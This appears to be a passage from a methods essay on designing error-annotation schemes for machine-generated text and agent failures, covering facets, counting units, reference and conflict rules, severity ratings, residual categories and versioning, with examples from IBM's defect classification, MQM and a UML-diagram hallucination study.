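A developer could shrink a catch-all label such as "other misalignment" by naming more types, but researchers have named types of written errors for decades without agreeing on a list. *A Survey of Error Annotation Schemes for Human and Machine Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2022) compared 22 schemes from 1991 to 2022, half for machine-written text and half for human writing such as learners' essays. The smallest had 4 categories and the largest 39, counting headings. Eleven of the papers named error types without defining them. Only two had compatible definitions, and they shared a first author. In the rest, either one name covered different errors or different names covered the same error.

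Huidrom and Belz also could not easily tell whether 12 of the schemes covered accuracy (errors of content), fluency (errors of grammar and style) or both. Nine of those 12 were for human writing, so the boundary between accuracy and fluency is clearer for machine-written text. Huidrom and Belz had hoped to base a new scheme on the error types that most papers shared, but the papers shared little beyond added, omitted, replaced and repeated content.

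Software developers and translation companies have dealt with the same problem for longer. Their experience and the trouble with hallucination as a category support several design rules, though each has a drawback.

### Decide what the labels are for

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed a taxonomy and judged that about a third relied on their authors' own sense of what seemed reasonable. The method Nickerson and colleagues propose starts by identifying who will use the taxonomy and what they want from it. For example, someone comparing computers by processing power has to record memory and processor speed, while someone comparing them by how people use them has to record other things, such as how many programs can run at once.

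A taxonomy's purpose affects how quickly it becomes outdated. When Nickerson and colleagues classified mobile phone applications, they left out device type and network speed because a taxonomy based on such technology could soon be out of date. They instead classified applications by whether the user and the application interact in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. By the same reasoning, the category "decoder error" would become outdated faster than "claim that the document doesn't support", because a later system may have no separate decoder.

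The purpose often becomes clear late. Nickerson and colleagues say they sometimes worked it out only halfway through, by asking what their draft categories had in common. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) found in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* that only 53% of 160 articles that built a taxonomy made the purpose clear.

### Name the reference and the conflict rule

The false birthplace example showed that a label means little to readers who don't know the reference behind it. Each category's definition should therefore state the reference and conflict rule.

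The study *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* is a good precedent for stating the reference. A class diagram shows the parts of a planned program and how they relate. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, 20 exercises three times each. Each exercise described a program in ordinary language, and the model had to produce code for a diagram. The researchers sorted the errors into eleven types in three groups, and each group has its own reference:

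- *Prompt Faithfulness* compares the reasoning with the written requirements. In one exercise, about a film shop, the model added a "Supplier" that the requirements never mention.
- *Code Faithfulness* compares the diagram code with the reasoning. In another exercise, the model planned a bank account with a number and a balance, but its code contained only the balance.
- *Reasoning Quality* concerns faults within the reasoning, such as using a symbol that means something else.

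However, the study's definitions need a rule for when the requirements and the model's reasoning conflict, and it doesn't give one. Suppose the reasoning adds the unsupported "Supplier" but the code leaves it out. The diagram then matches the requirements, but the omission still counts as a "dropped step" because the code departs from the plan. If the requirements took precedence over the reasoning, the omission would count as a correction.

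An experiment in the same study suggests that the gap matters in practice. The researchers had three other models compare their diagram code with their own reasoning and look for discrepancies. This check lowered two models' average scores by 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points and raised the third's by 0.8. One explanation the researchers offer is that matching the code to the reasoning doesn't help if the reasoning is wrong.

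The main objection to this rule is that some requests, such as whether a user should change careers, have no agreed reference. Annotators should be able to answer "no agreed reference", and evaluators should report how many outputs received that answer instead of counting them as correct. This leaves part of a general-purpose model's work unmeasured, but forcing annotators to pick a reference would only hide that gap.

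### Fix the unit of counting

In the run where an agent misread a warehouse schedule, the error count ranged from 1 to 11 depending on whether annotators counted root causes, steps or spans. Two teams can use the same definitions and still publish totals that can't be compared if one counts claims and the other counts runs.

The UML study defines a unit of error for most of its types. An "unsupported entity" is one class, an "unsupported relation" is one link between classes, and an "over-specific detail" is one property or number. This also made agreement easier to measure, because two annotators matched only if they found the same error in the same place.

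The right unit for counting failures depends on the purpose. A company that sent a false date to 50 shops wants to know how many messages to correct, while its developers want to know how many faults to repair. Annotators can meet both needs by choosing one main unit and marking each failure that follows from an earlier one. In the warehouse run, they would record six faulty steps and mark five of them as consequences of the first. Tracing these links takes time and is sometimes guesswork, so evaluators who only need a success rate for whole runs can skip it.

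### Ask separate questions instead of building one tree

A *facet* is one independent question that annotators ask about every failure. The best-known precedent is IBM's *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), in which programmers recorded the *type* of each software defect separately from its *trigger*, the condition that exposed it. For example, the code might not check a value before using it (the type), and this might cause a failure only when the system is recovering from a crash (the trigger).

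The separate questions led to different remedies. In the records of one serious kind of operating system fault, the corruption of main memory, the main trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of what a program allows. Unlucky timing had triggered only 12.4% of these defects, although IBM staff commonly believed it was the main reason they surfaced. That belief favored testing the software on many hardware configurations. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find many more of the defects for the same money or less.

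Combining two facets can reveal something that neither does alone. In one design review, the product connected to many others, but reviewers had found no defects in those connections by considering compatibility. The design might have been excellent, or the review might have been poor. Chillarege and colleagues checked who had taken part and found that the team lacked experience with other products, so the developers held a second review.

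Nickerson and colleagues give a formal definition of a taxonomy built this way:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Here each D is a facet and each C is one of its possible answers. The answers within a facet must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so that each failure gets exactly one answer per facet. Annotators no longer have to choose between calling a false claim in a summary a factuality error and calling it a faithfulness error. They answer one question about whether the claim is true and another about whether the source supports it.

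A tree makes the same distinctions less efficiently because it has to repeat them on every branch. Huidrom and Belz (2023) had this problem when they merged 15 schemes in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*. Omissions, additions and substitutions could each involve a name, a number, a reversed meaning or something else, and each could be major or minor. They therefore took four questions out of the tree: what kind of meaning changed, whether the error involved one word or several, how severe it was, and whether the words carried content or only grammar. Their final tree has 11 end points. Including every combination of answers would raise that to 11 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 352, while asking the questions separately requires only 11 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 21 answer options in total.

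Their scheme covers only text whose content depends wholly or largely on the input, such as translations and descriptions of data. They write that it is much less clear what counts as an error in freer text, and they hadn't yet tested whether annotators could use the scheme.

#### Questions that annotators can answer

The answers to a facet are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. Chillarege and colleagues rejected the question "where did this defect enter the process?" because answering it requires programmers to speculate, and they called the results opinion surveys rather than measurements. In their scheme, the programmer who repairs a defect chooses its type based on the repair, which they know because they just made it. The type is "assignment" if they corrected a few wrong values and "function" if they had to change the design.

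The consensus taxonomy uses a similar test for text. An annotator could correct an omission by adding text, an addition by removing text, and a substitution by replacing text. This test works when a source determines the correct text. But if a chatbot with no price list invents a train fare, an annotator could delete the fare or replace it with the real one, so the error could be classed as an addition or a substitution. For open answers, it is safer to ask whether the reference supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators should record the cause as a separate facet, with "unknown" as the usual first answer.

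Facets are rarely independent in practice, because the answer to one question sometimes determines the answer to another. For example, a claim that contradicts an accurate source is always false. This overlap makes some questions redundant for some failures, but it doesn't make the answers wrong. Designers can drop a facet if its answers almost always follow from the others.

### Record severity separately, and say for whom

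A wrong number can be a misprinted page reference or a tenfold overdose, so the type of an error doesn't determine its severity. IBM already rated severity from 1 to 4, and Chillarege and colleagues treated it as a measure of a defect's effect, separate from the type and trigger. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the translation framework behind the error scores of Freitag and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. According to W3C's *MQM Terminology*, each error has a type, a severity level and a root cause. The usual severity levels are minor, major and critical. In *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, novice raters received an explanation of severity along with the list of error types.

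Keeping severity separate also lets readers change the weights later. Suppose one system makes ten minor errors and one major error, and another makes two major errors. If a minor error adds 1 penalty point and a major one adds 5, the first system gets 15 points and the second gets 10, so the second looks better. A hospital might decide that a major error should add 20 points. The totals are then 30 and 40, and the first system looks better. Readers can make this calculation only if they have the separate counts.

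The severity of an error depends on the reader as well as the text. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) argue in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that existing hallucination categories describe how a text relates to a reference but ignore how it relates to the reader. These categories give the same label to a cautiously worded falsehood, which a reader may notice and disregard, and a confident one, which the reader may act on and be harmed by.

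Müller and colleagues propose a user questionnaire with ten statements, two for each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logical coherence, misleading presentation, and response to the user's guidance. In their study, 193 people completed it a total of 386 times, taking 4.2 minutes on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the models' factual accuracy at 0.34, the ease of checking sources at 0.18, and the honesty of the presentation at 0.09. Users were therefore less satisfied with how the models presented information than with its accuracy, which a list of false claims would not show.

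But these ratings can't replace severity. Müller and colleagues state that the scale measures how reliable a model seems, and they haven't compared it with any objective measure of hallucination. A reader who believes a persuasive falsehood may rate it highly, so the most harmful answers could receive some of the best scores. The participants also knew they were trying to provoke errors, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

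Annotators can avoid some of the difficulty by naming a reader and a use before they rate anything. A second annotator can check a rating of "major for a patient deciding on a dose", but if the rating is only "major", each annotator may imagine a different reader. However, severity ratings from a medical test won't transfer to a travel assistant, even if all the other facets do. Recording how confidently the claim is worded also helps, since annotators can judge that from the text without guessing what the reader did next.

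### Leave room for failures that nobody expected

The IBM researchers began with five defect types: function, initialization, checking, assignment and documentation. These were enough to explain the defects in their first project. The number grew to eight as they moved towards use in production. One new type covered timing faults, which hadn't arisen in the first project because its software did only one thing at a time. Another covered mistakes in combining different versions of a program, which are a problem in large projects.

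Language models have changed in similar ways. For example, translation systems started refusing to translate. A scheme therefore needs a residual class, and its designers need to plan what to do when that class grows. Nickerson and colleagues say a useful taxonomy must have room for new questions and answers, because otherwise it may soon become obsolete.

Annotators may misuse a residual class such as "other" by putting hard cases in it. If half the failures marked "other" fit an existing type, the growth of that class is better evidence of unclear instructions than of new behaviour. Designers can reduce this misuse by providing separate labels for "fits no type" and "can't tell". Thomson and Reiter's 2020 scheme for basketball reports made roughly this distinction, with one label for other errors and another for statements that annotators couldn't check.

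It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a revision. A team might agree to review the types whenever "fits no type" exceeds 10% of failures, or whenever it becomes more common than the smallest named type. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but fixing one makes the problem harder to ignore. In the public complaints about agents, 43.1% of reports had the label "other misalignment", so either threshold would have led to a revision before the types were published.

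A new category should still be added only if two people can apply it in the same way. The researchers in the UML study noticed what looked like circular reasoning in their first 20 records but left it out of their list because they couldn't agree on where it began and ended. The behaviour may well be real, but including it would have added noise to every later count.

Types can also become empty. Nickerson and colleagues suggest checking that every answer to every question applies to at least one object, and removing any answer that doesn't. Failure types need an exception, because if a system stops producing repetitive translations, the count of zero is worth reporting, and a later system might produce them again. Designers can keep the empty type in the published list but leave it off the form that annotators see.

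### Test agreement on a newer system

Categories usually fit the system that their designers studied, because the designers revised the definitions until they did. Testing the categories on a later system is fairer. The UML researchers did part of this by annotating one run of each exercise with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The types still applied, but their shares changed a great deal:

| Group | Share of errors, R1 | Share of errors, V4-Pro | Errors per run, R1 | Errors per run, V4-Pro |
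|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Faithfulness | 30.9% | 56.7% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Code Faithfulness | 48.2% | 5.8% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning Quality | 20.9% | 37.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published shares and averages, because a group's share can rise merely because another group shrinks. Here the other two groups also became somewhat more common per run, though with only 20 runs of the newer model, that increase may be chance. The fall in Code Faithfulness errors is large enough to be harder to attribute to chance. All six that remained were contradictions between the plan and the code, so three of the eleven types had no cases.

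The shift also affects how much agreement to expect between annotators. Before the two annotators discussed the 40 R1 records they had labelled separately, their matching score was 94% for Code Faithfulness, 80% for Prompt Faithfulness and 62% for Reasoning Quality. (A score of 100% means both marked exactly the same errors. Unlike kappa, the score doesn't correct for chance agreement.) The group they agreed on most had nearly disappeared in the newer model, while the group they agreed on least had grown. If agreement within each group stayed the same, the change in mix alone would lower their overall score from about 82% to roughly 74%. The study doesn't report agreement for the newer model, so the actual change is unknown.

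The MAST paper, which lists failures in teams of agents, did measure annotators' agreement on systems not used to develop its categories, and agreement fell only slightly. Such tests don't guarantee anything about the next generation of systems. A team with a small budget may also prefer to spend its annotators' time on the system its customers use. But labelling even 50 failures from a newer model twice would probably reveal the worst ambiguities before a scheme became a standard.

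### Publish versions with a way to convert between them

Revising a scheme keeps it relevant but makes old and new counts harder to compare. Four of IBM's original five defect types (function, assignment, checking and documentation) remain in its later list of eight. The fifth, initialization, is no longer a separate type, but the new description of assignment defects mentions it as an example. To compare old data with new, someone could therefore add the old initialization and assignment counts together. Splitting new assignment counts into the two old types would require looking at the defects again.

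MQM deals with change partly through a shared core of common error types, with extensions for projects that need more detail. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, explain that the translation industry's view of quality was highly fragmented, partly because different kinds of projects have very different requirements. MQM's developers also numbered the versions of their list and asked anyone citing it to give the version number. If hallucination researchers had done the same, readers in 2022 would have known that "extrinsic" no longer meant what it had meant in 2020.

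When a scheme changes, readers need a mapping from the old types to the new ones, as well as a version number, so that they can convert earlier counts. Merged types are easy to convert, because the new count is the sum of the old ones. Split types require some new annotation. Suppose a scheme contains 1,520 extrinsic spans and its next version separates true additions from false ones. Annotators could draw 200 of the old spans at random and label them again. If 20 are true additions, the best estimate is that 10% of all the spans are, or 152, with a margin of error from about 90 to 215.

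Facets make some conversions between labels possible without new annotation. If annotators record both where a claim's material came from and whether the source contradicts the claim, a program can produce either the 2020 or the 2022 label from the same record.

Mapping old categories to new ones takes work that earns researchers little credit, and caring too much about old data can lead them to keep a bad definition. They could reasonably map each version only to the previous one and say when an old count can't be converted.

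### Three failures on one form

The rules are easier to judge when applied to real cases, so the table applies the same questions to a summary that credited a politician with an office he hadn't held, a wrong answer about geography, and an agent that cancelled the wrong hotel booking.

| Question | Summary | Open answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Calls Sadiq Khan a former London mayor | Places the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean | Cancels the wrong booking |
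| What is the unit? | Claim | Claim | Step |
| What is the reference? | The article | Facts about the world | The user's request and the booking records |
| What is the conflict rule? | The article overrides outside knowledge | The facts override the model's memory | The request decides which booking to cancel, and the records decide its details |
| How does the failure relate to the reference? | Neither supported nor contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
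| Does its material come from the reference? | Yes | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| Is the claim true? | No | No | Doesn't apply |
| Does it follow from an earlier failure? | No | No | Yes, opening the wrong email |
| How severe is it, and for whom? | Major for a newspaper's readers | Minor for someone doing a quiz | Critical for a guest arriving that night |
| What caused it? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

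A program could use the first column to assign the summary error both older labels, intrinsic under the origin definition and extrinsic under the contradiction definition. Researchers could then reproduce either count without rereading the article.

The agent's column records an error that an annotator would have missed by judging only the agent's final message. If someone later examines the run and finds that the wrong email was open because two confirmations looked alike, they could replace "unknown" in the last row without changing the rest of the record.

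A shared form doesn't make the three failures comparable in every respect. Adding two faulty claims to one faulty step doesn't give a meaningful total, because claims and steps are different units. An evaluator can compare error rates between systems that did the same task if the errors are counted in the same unit, and can compare severity only for the same kind of reader. Across tasks, the form mainly helps people see which differences come from the systems and which come from the rules.

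### When a narrow scheme is the better choice

The best argument against general categories is that one broad enough for every system may give a developer almost no idea what to change. In the table, the wrong ocean and the cancelled booking both count as "contradicted", yet they need different fixes. By contrast, the 2017 summarizer's builders named two specific faults, wrong details and repetition, and added a component to address each.

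IBM's types were useful partly because they pointed to particular stages of development. In one component, "function" defects had risen to almost half of the total by the last period, when testers were checking the whole system. Such defects should have been rare by then, because they usually come from the design. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that the component needed a new design review more than further testing, though their analysis was retrospective and they already knew the project had gone badly. The eight types apply to any software, but each organization has to learn what distribution to expect from its own process before it can draw such conclusions.

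The UML study offers direct evidence for narrow categories. The researchers turned two of their three groups into instructions, for example to justify every class with a quotation from the requirements. With these instructions, the average score of three models on 13 new exercises rose by 4.0 percentage points. Part of the gain may have come from using a longer and more careful prompt, because the comparison prompt only described the model as a helpful assistant that creates class diagrams. Even so, the instructions are more specific than anything a developer could derive from "contradicted" or "unsupported".

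Specialists in other areas have narrowed general schemes for similar reasons. In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) argue that a list of error categories designed around European languages has shortcomings for Asian ones, and propose an adapted version. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* adapts IBM's defect classification to mobile robots, whose designers sometimes repeated old mistakes because nobody had properly recorded the causes.

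Facets also take time to record. At IBM, this took from less than a minute to four minutes per defect, depending on the tracking software, but the programmers had just repaired the defect and knew it well. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found about 20 errors in each basketball story. Answering six questions about each error would mean about 120 decisions per story, or 20 minutes of extra work at ten seconds per decision. More questions also give annotators more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree on each of six facets 90% of the time, and their agreement is independent across facets, they agree on all six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

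Much of this work is avoidable. The unit, the reference and the conflict rule usually stay the same throughout a test, so its designers can state them once. Annotators can skip questions that nobody plans to analyse, and they can investigate causes only for severe failures. The shared set of questions can stay small if each project adds its own, much as MQM combines a core with extensions. A robotics team might add "which sensor?" and a translation team might add "which grammatical feature?"

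A purely narrow scheme is the right choice when one team controls a system with one stable task, everyone agrees on what counts as correct, and the labels only have to guide the next repair. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge summaries could do well with "missing allergy", "wrong dose" and "wrong patient". Nurses could apply these labels quickly, and each label would indicate who could fix the problem. The hospital should still note the model version and what counts as the correct record, which takes one line per test. If it later lets the same model answer patients' questions or book their appointments, "wrong dose" will still be useful, but the list will have no label for an appointment booked with the wrong doctor.
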